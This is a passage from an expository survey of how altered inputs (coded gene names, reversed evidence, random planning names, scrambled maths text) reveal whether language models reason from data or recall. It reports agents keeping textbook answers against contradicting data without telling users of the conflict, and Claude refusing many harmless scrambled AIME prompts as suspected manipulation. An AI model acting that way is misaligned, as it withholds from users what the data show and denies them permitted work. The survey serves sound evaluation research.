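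When PECAM1 was missing, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that it "is not in the dataset's gene list" but chose it anyway as "the only option left". The benchmark's rules give this answer full credit. Six agents made 16 runs on this question, all correct on the original data. Only five of the runs switched to PAX7 when the evidence supported it, and only three of those five also reported that the data could not answer the question when PECAM1 was missing.

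### Evidence-grounded accuracy

No grader can tell from one run whether an answer depended on the data. Two agents can do identical work on the original file and still behave differently when the file changes. Zhang and Li therefore score the runs together. Let *a*, *a*<sub>w</sub> and *a*<sub>r</sub> be an agent's answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed data, *k* the official answer, and *k*′ the answer that the reversed data support. *Evidence-grounded accuracy* is the share of cases that meet all three conditions:

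- *a* = *k*
- *a*<sub>w</sub> ≠ *a*, or the agent reports that the withdrawn data do not support an answer
- *a*<sub>r</sub> = *k*′

On the tendon question, accuracy is 100% and evidence-grounded accuracy is 3/16, or 19%. These are the percentages for all 18 questions:

| | Correct with data | Correct without data | Reversals followed | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
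| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni (a biomedical agent using Sonnet 5) | 100 | – | 67 | 39 |

The three Claude models, each running in Claude Code, averaged 95% with the data, 83% with only the question and background, and 41% on evidence-grounded accuracy. Two runs on the same data agreed 98% of the time, as did runs on the original and intact versions, so chance does not explain the changed answers.

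Haiku had the lowest accuracy but the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from changing its answer after the withdrawal without reporting that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li required an explicit report, all six agents scored between 17% and 28%.

The withdrawal condition is harsh on a multiple-choice test because the agent has to pick an answer. In 35% of runs with withdrawn evidence, the Claude agents reported that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but they still gave the official answer in 84% of those runs. Zhang and Li then added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". The agents never chose it on the original data but chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence. Credit for the official answer fell from 77% to 31%, so much of the apparent failure came from the answer format.

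The scoring also discourages agents from following changed evidence, since an agent that answers PAX7 on the reversed data gets no credit. Language models used as graders also favored runs that ignored the reversed evidence, even though they could read the agent's analysis. A run that followed the reversed evidence had only about an 11% chance of outscoring one that did not. That chance rose to 82% when the graders were told to give low marks to answers that the agent's own analysis did not support.

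### The same questions with coded genes

An agent may ignore reversed evidence because it analysed the data badly or because its knowledge of the genes prevailed. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name with a code such as G21386, in the data and in the text. The measurements stayed the same. These are the percentages with real names and with codes:

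| Names → codes | Claude models | GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87 → 27 | 87 → 30 | 87 → 27 |
| Correct with original data | 94 → 91 | 100 → 93 | 90 → 83 |
| Reversals followed | 58 → 93 | 53 → 93 | 53 → 87 |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39 → 69 | 20 → 57 | 23 → 53 |

Without the data, the agents' accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With the data, the Claude models answered 91% correctly, so they could work out the answers from the measurements alone. They also followed 93% of the reversals, so poor analysis cannot explain why they followed only 58% of the same reversals when they could see the names.

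In the planning tests, random names made models look weaker by removing something that had helped them. Here, hiding the names revealed an ability that the agents' prior knowledge had masked by drawing them away from the data. The ordinary score gap doesn't show this, because either knowledge or analysis was usually enough to reach the official answer. The gap was 3 points for the Claude models, which on its own would suggest that gene names hardly mattered.

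Hiding the names did not remove all prior knowledge. On one question, the models were right 80% of the time without data. They identified the study from its background text and reproduced its finding that genes linked to an eye disease are active in Müller glia, a type of retinal cell. Models had similarly identified planning problems behind random strings. When this question is left out, the Claude models' accuracy without data falls to 22%, and hiding the names still raises the share of reversals they followed from 54% to 93%.

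The codes did not stop agents from choosing by elimination either. When the relevant gene was missing, they checked the other three options against the data, found that none fitted and chose the fourth. This method partly relies on analyzing the data, so the 69% probably understates how much the agents used the data.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only ten questions and three runs per model, but the rise in reversals followed is larger than chance would easily explain. Across all 18 questions, however, the Claude agents followed 62% of reversals when they had answered correctly without data and 57% when they had not. The first figure should be lower if knowing the answer made agents ignore the data. But only three questions were hard to answer without data, and they differed from the rest in other ways, so the renaming experiment is better evidence.

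Zhang and Li also tried four synthetic genetics problems, for which the agents had little relevant knowledge. Opus 5.5 passed 42% of its runs, Sonnet 5 passed 17% and Haiku 4.5 passed none. Yet when the evidence was reversed, the answers changed to match it 53% of the time, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed (47%). Imprecise analysis seems to have been the main obstacle on these problems.

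Replacing names with codes can fail to rule out recall if a system has trained on the same codes. In *GenoMorph*, Halder, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts diseases from DNA sequences and a written question. Its F1 score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 when codes replaced the gene names, while text-only language models did far worse. They conclude that their system reasons about biological pathways instead of recalling which gene goes with which disease. However, each gene had the same code in the training and test data, so a system trained on the coded data could learn which disease goes with "gene_1", just as it could with the real name. Zhang and Li's agents were not trained on coded data.

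### When a scientist should distrust the data

A scientist who found PAX7 where PECAM1 should be might suspect an error in the file, and such errors are common. Toker, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Whose sample is it anyway?*, compared the recorded sex of human samples with the activity of sex-specific genes and found apparent mislabelling in 46% of the datasets. For the *Consensus Pituitary Atlas*, a collection of data on the mouse pituitary gland, researchers used three such genes to correct the recorded sex of five samples, two of them from a study of how a high-fat diet affects males and females differently. In both projects, the researchers were right to trust established biology over the labels.

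Data with two genes swapped look exactly like data with a labelling error. For another question, Zhang and Li edited the data so that the gene RHO, which is normally active in the eye's rod cells, appeared to be active in the cone cells instead. Sonnet 5 wrote that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered rods "from known biology, not from the RHO data". A biologist might well do the same, but evidence-grounded accuracy counts it as a failure. The wording of the tendon question adds to the problem, because it is about which gene the researchers used, and editing a file does not change that.

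Zhang and Li reply that agents also resisted reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. The agents followed 67% of these, compared with 61% of all reversals. But two of the seven questions about cell types and their proportions allow a second reasonable analysis. Of the other five, the agents always followed the reversal on four and never on the fifth, so the average across questions is 80%, compared with 58% for the eleven questions about gene activity. Distrust of implausible data may therefore explain more than the overall figures suggest, though five questions are very few.

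They also reply, more convincingly, that in most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict with the data. The researchers who corrected the mouse samples checked several genes and published the changes, whereas an agent that just gives the textbook answer leaves its user unaware that the data disagree. The agents did show some doubt, since they claimed full support from the data in only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer, compared with 84% of those that followed the reversal. Failing to act on evidence also appears to be common outside these questions. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that agents on hypothesis-testing tasks ignored evidence in 68% of the records of their work and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%.

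The renaming experiment cannot show whether agents overruled the data out of habit or reasonable suspicion. Both depend on an expectation about where a gene should be active, and agents have no such expectation when a code replaces the gene's name.

*Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) proposes running an analysis both with and without names to show how much a model's knowledge contributes. Claude received measurements for 100 genes per cancer and had to pick the 20 best drug targets from those measurements alone. For a type of colorectal cancer, it ranked the well-known gene KRAS first when it was given the gene's name, citing "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", which was not in the data. When a code replaced the name, Claude ranked KRAS fifth.

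Across four cancers, hiding the gene names changed 16% of the top 20 on average, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. The lists made with and without names both included all 11 targets of approved drugs, so this check could not have shown an advantage for the named version. Cuccarese does not claim that either version is better. Knowing that drugs can target KRAS is useful. But in the brain cancer glioblastoma, the obscure gene DPP8 fell from third to ninth when Claude could see the names, even though it had the strongest signal of one kind. The data can also reveal which gene a code stands for, because a mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer practically identifies KRAS.

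### When names are part of the evidence

With little data, a good scientist has to rely on knowledge of what the variables mean. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, asked five language models to predict numbers in 20 scientific datasets after seeing a few example rows. They measured the predictions with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. This table shows how much different names changed the median *R*² compared with no names, when the models had five examples:

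| Names in the prompt | Change in *R*² |
|---|---|
| Correct names | +0.343 |
| Correct names, but values on a different scale | +0.234 |
| Names from the right dataset on the wrong variables | +0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

Meaningful names on the wrong columns were nearly useless, so the benefit came from names that matched the values. With 100 examples, correct names raised the score by only 0.04. The score gap from hiding names therefore depends on how much data the models have, and a large gap may only mean that there were too few examples to determine the answer. Recall of the datasets probably does not explain the models' overall performance, because they did about as well as conventional methods even on six datasets released after their training data ended.

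Ma and colleagues also built tasks in which the examples could not reveal the answer. One concerns how far a loaded beam bends. For a rectangular beam of width *w* and depth *d*, the bending is proportional to 1/(*wd*³), so depth matters much more than width. In every example, *w* and *d* were equal, so the examples fit 1/(*w*³*d*) equally well. The formulas differ when *w* and *d* do. If *w* is 1 and *d* is 2, *wd*³ is 8 and *w*³*d* is 2. A solver can choose between them only by using the variable names. The models generally followed the names, and swapping "width" and "depth" reversed the relation they predicted.

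Ma and colleagues then replaced examples with ones that contradicted the relation implied by the variable names. They scored predictions from +1 for that relation to −1 for its opposite. After five contradicting examples, the median score was −0.86 with the names hidden and −0.24 with them shown. After 20, the names had almost no influence. Four of the five models updated their predictions roughly in line with Bayes' rule, giving their prior less weight as evidence accumulated.

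Zhang and Li's agents kept their answers against evidence from far more than 20 cells. Even an ideal Bayesian might distrust a large file, although this looks less rational than distrusting a small one. If someone has swapped two gene labels, every cell in the file will show the same error, and having more cells does not make a swap less likely.

Some questions have no answer in the data. Mohsin, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?*, studied methods that infer which variables cause which. Suppose *Y* = *bX* plus random noise, with both *X* and the noise following a normal distribution. One can then choose *c* and another normal noise term so that *X* = *cY* plus noise produces data with the same distribution. Observations of smoking and lung cancer could fit either direction, but anyone who knows what the words mean can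 tell that smoking is the cause.

Mohsin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the direction between pairs of directly linked variables from five standard test networks. The prompt contained descriptions of the variables but no measurements:

| Prompt | Correct, out of 1,280 |
|---|---|
| Named variables | 1,143 (89%) |
| Name of the test network removed | 1,114 (87%) |
| Anonymous variables | 1,052 (82%) |
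| Descriptions shuffled between variables | 705 (55%) |

The high score with anonymous variables suggests that the prompts still revealed much about what the variables were. The score dropped after shuffling partly because Claude declined to answer more often, and 73% of the directions it did give were correct. Because the prompt gave Claude only the variables' meaning to reason from, a lower score here does not show poor reasoning.

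The same problem affects a more pessimistic study, *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026), which replaced variable names with placeholders in three sets of causal questions. The accuracy of smaller models fell by 7.6 percentage points on CLadder, 27.0 on CRASS and 11.1 on e-CARE. For nine leading models, it fell by 29.6 points on CRASS and 18.0 on e-CARE. Yu and Zhou see little evidence that the models reason about causal structure without familiar words. The CLadder result supports this reading best, because CLadder questions state the probabilities needed to answer them. CRASS and e-CARE ask about everyday causes and effects, so placeholders may remove the information needed to choose between answers.

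### Removing knowledge in steps

Researchers can also remove information gradually to see which parts matter. Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PHYSGYM*, gave models 97 simulated physics problems. In each, the model chose values for some variables, saw the result and tried to find the equation behind it, with up to 100 experiments. At the first level, it received a full description of the situation. The later levels removed this description, then the meanings of the variables, and finally their usual symbols, such as *m* for mass. The models are now old, but the design is still useful:

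| Problems solved, out of 97 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description | 64 | 61 | 22 |
| Meanings of variables | 48 | 40 | 20 |
| Usual symbols only | 35 | 31 | 21 |
| Symbols such as var_1 | 30 | 27 | 12 |

Each model solved four to nine fewer problems when the symbols were replaced. Gemini and o4-mini each solved about 30 fewer when the description and the variables' meanings were removed. A solver with a full description can derive the equation from the laws of physics, which is also reasoning, while a solver without one has to find the equation by experiment. The two scores therefore measure different abilities. Gemini's successful runs used about twice as many experiments at the last level as at the first (20.6 against 10.6). Claude was not a reasoning model and had a tenth of the others' token limit, which may explain why it gained so little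 from the extra information.

A model sometimes solved a problem only when it had less information. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models use prior knowledge inconsistently. It also fits Zhang and Li's finding that knowledge can interfere with analysis, although some of these cases could be due to chance.

### Equations without familiar names

Hiding variable names reduced performance much more in *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3-32B on 63 systems of differential equations. These equations describe how quantities such as populations or chemical concentrations change over time. In each of 100 rounds, the model proposed equations and was then shown how well the best one fitted the data. It recovered 17 of the 63 systems exactly with the usual names, but only 2 when labels such as *x*₀ and *x*₁ replaced them.

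Abhyankar and colleagues attribute the difference largely to recall, which is plausible because many of the systems appear in textbooks. But a name can also help someone who doesn't remember the equation. If they know that a variable is a population, they may expect its growth to level off. The test does not separate recall from this use of general knowledge. With anonymous labels, Qwen's equations usually had the wrong form but still fitted the data fairly closely, with a normalised error of around 10⁻⁴. As with the beam, limited data may fit several equations.

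The full LLM-ACES method did much better on anonymous data. The language model only suggests which operations, such as sines or exponentials, an equation might contain. A conventional program then fits the equations, and the method collects new data where the best candidates disagree. With Qwen3-32B, it found the right form for an average of 69% of the equations in each system. This measure is more lenient than exact recovery because it ignores the numerical coefficients. Most of this success probably came from the conventional program and the new data. On a subset of 30 systems, the full method recovered 26, and it still recovered 23 when a simple search rule replaced the language model.

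## What a score gap does and does not establish

When neutral labels replaced the names of variables, Qwen3-32B recovered 2 systems of equations instead of 17, while the Claude agents' accuracy on gene questions fell by only 3 points. The large gap may partly reflect the loss of information that any scientist would use, and the small one hides how often the agents ignored the data. The size of a gap therefore means little without knowing what else the alteration changed. This table sets the seven cases side by side:

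| Case | What changed | What stayed the same | Comparison | Example of a gap | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | Subject matter | Logical form | People | Believability shifted Qwen2.5-32B's direct answers by 35 points | Gemini 2.5 Flash answered ordinary and nonsense versions alike 99% of the time |
| Changed rules | A rule, such as the number base | General procedure | None | GPT-4, base 10 to base 9: 98% → 39% | Leading models in 2025 lost up to 40–60 points on complex programs with new rules |
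| Letter strings | Order of the alphabet | Types of change | Adults and children | GPT-4o, Latin letters to symbols: 85% → 48% | GPT-5.4: 99% in a shuffled alphabet, with no score for the usual one |
| Planning | Every name | Rules and solutions | Conventional planners | GPT-4: 210 → 1 of 600 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 245 → 231 of 360 |
| Linguistics puzzles | Spelling | Grammatical rules | 172 people, on six puzzles | Best models: 59% → 48% | No scores in altered spelling for 2026 models |
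| Texts and tables | Names and figures | Sentences and questions | None | GPT-5.4-Mini, hardest football questions: 77% → 58% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, fictitious texts: 95.7% → 92.3% |
| Scientific data | Gene names | Measurements | The same agents without data | Claude models: 94% → 91% | Reversed evidence followed (same study): 58% → 93% |

These gaps are not on a common scale, so the table cannot show which alteration is hardest. People attempted altered items in only three of the seven cases.

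### From a gap to a conclusion

Researchers usually want to conclude from a gap that a model relied on its prior to solve the original versions. That conclusion needs five premises, and each of them has failed in at least one case:

1. The two versions are equally difficult for a solver who doesn't use the prior. In the school mathematics problems, the new numbers were larger, which made the arithmetic harder.
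2. The model understood the altered instructions. Llama 3.1 405B did badly on analogies with invented symbols, but it also had trouble naming a symbol's neighbours.
3. The altered version requires no extra work. Moving two places along a shuffled alphabet takes some counting, which Webb and colleagues blame for GPT-4's failures.
4. The alteration removed nothing that a good solver needs. Without the words "width" and "depth", nobody could tell from the examples which dimension matters more to a loaded beam.
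5. The model did not recognise the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified four of the eight planning domains behind their random strings.

Misunderstood instructions, extra work and missing information make the gap too large. Recognizing the original item makes it too small, because the model regains the knowledge that the alteration was meant to remove. Unequal difficulty can make the gap too large or too small.

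Errors at several steps can combine to produce a large score gap even if the model never uses its prior. Suppose a model solves 90% of the original versions by reasoning alone. On the altered versions, it understands the instructions 95% of the time, completes the extra work 70% of the time, and then reasons as well as before. If these steps are independent, it scores 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 60%, which is 30 points lower than on the originals.

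Even if all five premises hold, the gap measures only the net effect of the prior. If familiar names help a model on 12% of items and mislead it on another 9%, the gap is 3 points, even though the names changed the result on 21% of items.

### Absolute and relative gaps

The same scores can also be described in very different ways. Let *o* be the share of items a model solves in the original version and *a* the share it solves in the altered version. The absolute gap is *o* − *a*, in percentage points. The relative gap, (*o* − *a*)/*o*, is the fall as a share of the original score. Tighidet and colleagues also report an error ratio, (1 − *a*)/(1 − *o*), which is the model's error rate on altered versions divided by its error rate on the originals. A fourth measure is the difference in log odds between *o* and *a*, the same kind of difference Hu and Frank used for their demand gap.

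This table applies all four measures to the planning results of Corrêa and colleagues:

| | Solved out of 360, plain → random names | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Error ratio | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 → 231 | 3.9 points | 5.7% | 1.12 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 → 203 | 8.3 points | 12.9% | 1.24 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 205 → 152 | 14.7 points | 25.9% | 1.34 | 0.59 |
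| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 → 142 | 5.3 points | 11.8% | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 → 93 | 17.8 points | 40.8% | 1.32 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 → 0 | 5.6 points | 100% | 1.06 | infinite |

GPT-4.1 looks about as robust as Gemini 2.5 Pro when the score gap is measured in points. It is the least robust model in the table by the relative gap and the most robust by the error ratio. The relative gap is the most sensible measure here, since GPT-4.1 solved nothing once the names were removed.

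GPT-4.1's absolute gap is small because of a *floor effect*, meaning a score near zero has little room to fall. The model had only 20 solutions to lose. GPT-3.5 solved no problems in either vocabulary, so its gap was zero.

A *ceiling effect* occurs at the other end of the scale. Gemini 3 Pro solved all 45 Spanner problems with both plain and random names. Random names may still have made the problems harder for it, but not hard enough to make it fail any, so only a harder set could reveal this.

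Both effects can mislead someone who ranks models by their gaps. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a smaller gap on the fictitious texts than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.4 points versus 3.4), but it got only 77% of the fictitious questions right, compared with Claude's 92%. Tighidet and colleagues therefore rank models by their scores on fictitious texts and list the gap and the error ratio beside them.

Log odds reduce the problem by stretching the scale near both ends. A fall from 97% to 95% counts as 0.53, more than a fall from 60% to 50% (0.41). But log odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so Hu and Frank had to leave one model out of a graph.

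Totals also hide changes in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19 fewer problems with random names overall, but it solved 10 more in Spanner and 12 fewer in Childsnack. These changes affect how certain a gap is. If *b* is the share of items that a model solves only in the original version, *c* the share it solves only in the altered version, and *n* the number of items, the gap is *b* − *c* and its standard error is about

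√((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*).

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the results by domain imply that it lost at least 18 problems and gained at least 4. If there were no others, the 95% confidence interval for its 3.9-point gap would run from 1.4 to 6.4 points. If it lost 43 problems and gained 29, the gap would be the same, but the interval would run from −0.7 to 8.5 and include zero. Only results for each problem can show which case is closer to the truth.

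### Subtracting the human drop

If an alteration makes an item harder for anyone, one could subtract people's drop from the model's. With *M* for the model's score and *H* for people's, the human-adjusted gap is

(*M*<sub>o</sub> − *M*<sub>a</sub>) − (*H*<sub>o</sub> − *H*<sub>a</sub>).

On the six linguistics puzzles in their human trial, Khouja and colleagues report that scores dropped 8.6 points for models and 5.7 for people, a difference of 2.9 points. For reasoning models, they appear to report a drop of 5.8 points, almost the same as for people, though their wording is ambiguous and 5.8 may instead be an estimate of the human drop. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that most of the models' drop on these puzzles came from the unfamiliar spelling rather than from lost knowledge of the languages.

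However, the result depends heavily on which estimates are used. Subtracting the human drop from the larger model drop in the paper's appendix, 12.8 points, leaves 7.1. In an analysis that allowed for differences between puzzles, the human drop was 5.8 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 12. Subtracting that range from the 8.6-point model drop gives about −3 to 9 points.

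Floor effects make the gap even harder to interpret. Only 57% of participants given the original spelling and 43% of those given an altered one scored above random guessing. Cheating is probably not a major problem, because excluding suspected cheats and careless participants hardly changed the estimate.

People and models also start from different scores. If removing meaning from the items deprives people of some useful knowledge too, subtracting their drop from the models' drop removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

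With letter strings, the adjustment makes the gap larger. GPT-4o scored 37 points lower on symbols than on Latin letters, while children scored 5 points higher, so the adjusted gap is 42 points. Human scores may be best used mainly to check that the altered items are solvable and not much harder than the originals. Hodel and West used their students' scores this way, and not as a standard for judging GPT-3.

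### Two hasty conclusions

A gap doesn't show that a model cannot reason, even if the prior caused all of it. Some researchers conclude that it does, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did with school mathematics problems. But suppose a model can work out 80% of the items in either version, and its prior supplies the answers to half of the rest in the original version. It will score 90% on the original versions, and reasoning alone will still get it 80% on the altered ones.

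A model's score on the altered items is better evidence of ability than the gap. Wu and colleagues found that models usually did better than chance under changed rules, "suggesting some degree of the targeted ability". A score of zero would be more worrying, but it can have causes other than a lack of ability. For example, GPT-4 solved no planning problems with random names, but in that test a single wrong step made the whole plan fail.

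The absence of a gap does not establish that a model is reasoning, either. GPT-3.5 had no gap in planning because it solved none of the problems. A model may also recognise the original item despite the changes, know the altered version from its training data, or apply a memorised routine that still works after renaming.

A model may also have two ways of reaching the same answer, as the gene questions show. Zhang and Li classified each correct answer by how the same agent responded when they removed or reversed the evidence. Fewer than half of the Claude agents' correct answers changed appropriately in both cases. For about a fifth, the agent kept its answer when the evidence was removed but changed it to match the reversed evidence, as one would expect if it had eliminated the other options. For a similar share, it kept its answer both times, which suggests recall.

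### Pattern matching, a continuum or extra demands

The best evidence for pattern matching is that some gaps depend on how familiar the original material is. In the harder linguistics puzzles, scores fell more for languages with more speakers. When GPT-4 answered directly, it added better in bases common in computing than in bases 9 and 11. A general difficulty with unfamiliar problems would not explain either pattern. But models must do more than match patterns on familiar names, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 planning problems without meaningful names, including 134 in domains it never identified.

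Wu and colleagues' view that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum fits these mixed results, perhaps too easily, since it is compatible with almost any score on the altered items between zero and the original score. The view would be easier to test if it predicted which alterations lower scores most, for instance that the drop depends on how rare a rule is in the training data.

Hu and Frank's work supports a different explanation, that auxiliary demands hide a model's abilities. Besides comparing models of different sizes, they tested OLMo 7B at ten points during training. The model began to do well on number puzzles earlier in training when it could choose from a list of answers than when it had to write the digits. An evaluator who used only the written test would have concluded that the ability appeared later than it did.

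Hu and Frank did not find this pattern on trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more. The answer is $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. Larger models strongly preferred the intuitive wrong answer, and model size had no statistically significant effect on the demand gap.

If auxiliary demands cause most score gaps, the gaps should shrink as models improve, and in planning they have. But newer models have also had more opportunity to learn from published altered problems, so the trend does not show that auxiliary demands caused the gaps. Nearly every alteration adds some work, so it is easy to attribute a failure to an added demand after the fact. As with the letter strings, a convincing test would remove the demand but keep the content unfamiliar.

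### Symbols with misleading associations

One way to separate these causes is to keep the extra work constant and vary only what the new symbols suggest. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) did this with addition. It replaced the digits, the plus sign and the equals sign with other symbols, and gave the model a table of the replacements. In one prompt, "what" meant 3, "is" meant 4 and "France" meant plus, so the sum 34825 + 6071 read "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct answer is 40896, but the words suggest "Paris".

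The researchers wrote five additions in five kinds of symbols and ran each prompt ten times, so each percentage of correct answers in this table comes from 50 runs:

| | Nonsense strings | Random words | A statement | A request for a longer text | A question with a one-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 90 | 82 | 60 | 40 |
| o1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 88 |
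| DeepSeek-R1 | 96 | 90 | 82 | 60 | 40 |

All five conditions require the same lookups and sums. GPT-4o attempted the addition every time, so it understood the task, but its accuracy still fell from 94% to 40%. Tokenisation is an unlikely explanation, because nonsense strings usually split into more tokens than ordinary words, yet they gave the best results. The words' associations are therefore the most likely cause of the drop.

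The exact sizes of the drops are less certain. Each condition had only five sets of symbols, and running the same prompt ten times does not make up for that. Some of the sentences also contain phrases such as "answer in one word", which a model might take as an instruction. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 have identical scores in four of the five conditions, which is unlikely to happen by chance, so one row may contain a copying error. The study measures how much misleading words lower scores, but it reports no scores for the same sums in ordinary digits, so the benefit of using those digits is unknown.

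o1's results weigh against De Leeuw and colleagues' conclusion that language models have no genuine reasoning ability. It got all 200 answers right in the first four conditions and 47 of 50 in the last, which should count as evidence of reasoning if GPT-4o's failures count as evidence against it. The researchers also suggest that a chain of thought can make a model more likely to be misled by an item's wording, because only the two reasoning models ever answered the question or request instead of the sum. But o1 did this in only three runs and was still the most accurate model overall.

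### Scrambled text with the same mathematics

Another approach keeps the content but makes the text harder to read. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It used 13 methods, including reversing the words, alternating the letters of two problems and writing the text along a winding path in a grid. Where necessary, the prompt explained how to undo the change. The researchers used programs to check that they could recover the original text. The numbers, mathematics and answers stayed the same.

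On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for the small model Nemotron-7B. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because Claude refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to manipulate the model. Anyone who saw only the scores would have thought that Claude reasoned about as poorly as Nemotron-7B on scrambled text.

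The direction of the text alone could make a large difference. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3's score fell from 16% to about 1%. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from decoding the text or from the effects of decoding it.

Golikov and colleagues describe the difficulty as unchanged, but this is true only of the mathematics, because the model must also decode the text. Scrambling also does not prevent recall. Once GPT-5.4 has decoded a problem, it has the original wording and can use any solution it has memorised. Its small drop in score therefore shows that it handles strange formatting well, but does not rule out contamination.

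A further experiment removed the need for decoding. Models had to solve several ordinary, unrelated problems in one response, and the researchers scored only the last. All the open models they tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when they had to solve others first. Writing a long text before the main task can therefore reduce accuracy by itself. An altered version that requires more reasoning, as renamed planning problems do, may reduce accuracy in the same way. This would create a gap even if the model did not use its prior.

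### A design for capability evaluations

These problems suggest how to design a better test. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can plan or analyse data in an unfamiliar setting. The evaluation should include the following:

1. *Paired items.* Each altered version should have the same solution procedure as its original. The evaluator should record which items the model solves in both versions, in only one or in neither.
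2. *Several fresh alterations of each item.* One vocabulary can be unrepresentative, as when QwQ-32B solved between 5% and 47% of the same planning puzzles depending on the new names. Published alterations may also end up in training data. Because alterations of the same item are not independent, confidence intervals should treat them as a group, as Tighidet and colleagues do with all the questions about one text.
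3. *A comprehension check that covers every skill the altered rule requires.* GPT-4 could name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet but was bad at judging how far apart two letters were.
4. *People working on the same items.* They should be skilled enough to score well above guessing, and should get the same instructions and practice for both versions.
5. *An equal reasoning budget.* Both versions need the same settings and a token limit high enough that few responses reach it. The choice of setting matters, since Long and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's score on letter strings from 89% to 99% just by increasing its reasoning effort from low to high. The evaluator should also report how many tokens each version used.
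6. *A condition that supplies the original names.* The prompt keeps the altered wording but adds a glossary.
7. *A search of the transcripts for recognition.* The evaluator can look for the original names and report those items separately, while checking for refusals. People should read a sample too, because models are not always reliable at this kind of work. When Khouja and colleagues asked language models to find faulty reasoning steps, the models missed real errors and reported false ones.
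8. *Both scores.* The gap can be calculated from them, but they cannot be recovered from the gap.

The glossary helps to divide the gap into two parts. If *g* is the score with a glossary, then

*o* − *a* = (*o* − *g*) + (*g* − *a*).

The score gap has two parts. The first is the points lost by working in strange words even when the model knows their meanings, and the second is the points gained by being told the meanings. For GPT-4 on Blocksworld with misleading names, the first was about 25 points and the second about 10. This split is imperfect because a glossary also lets the model use what it knows about the original subject.

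An evaluator can give a model the solution method as well as the names. Khouja and colleagues gave four models written steps for solving two linguistics puzzles, and the average score on the versions with altered spelling rose from 66% to 76%. Finding the rules was therefore part of the difficulty, though two puzzles are too few to estimate how large a part.

Different decisions call for different scores:

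| Result | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|
| Original score | Whether to use the model for ordinary work with familiar names and facts |
| Altered score | Whether to rely on it where the names or rules are new, as in a company's private database |
| Lowest score across alterations | Whether to use it where someone could tamper with the names |
| Score with a glossary | Whether explaining unfamiliar terms to the model is worthwhile |
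| Share of reversed evidence followed | Whether to trust it with data that may contradict the textbooks |
| Score gap, with the checks above | Whether a benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to measure |

The gap should not decide which model to buy or deploy, because a model can have a small gap by doing badly on the original versions. The highest score matters most to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could carry out a dangerous task. A low score on the altered versions would be falsely reassuring, because a user can supply the familiar names and explanations that those versions leave out.

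## Renamed and neutral scenarios in safety evaluations

Safety evaluators want to know what dangerous things a model can do and what it tends to do when it has a choice. Changing the content of a test affects measurements of these two things differently.

A test of dangerous capability should let a model use everything it knows, so altered versions of the test can understate the risk. They can still help evaluators judge whether a success would extend to new problems. Suppose a model finds the flaw in a program from a public security exercise, but may have read the solution. If it still finds the flaw after evaluators rename and rearrange everything in the program, it can probably find similar flaws in unpublished programs.

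In a test of behaviour, the content may be part of what causes the behaviour. A model may bargain hard with a rival firm and give way to a friend, and neutral wording would not uncover some truer tendency beneath the two. If *r*(*f*) is how often a behaviour occurs in wording *f*, and *p*(*f*) is the share of real use that resembles *f*, the overall rate in use is

Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *p*(*f*) *r*(*f*).

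For severe harms, the highest *r*(*f*) matters too, since one rare situation can be enough.

### The same game as a deal, a quarrel and bare symbols

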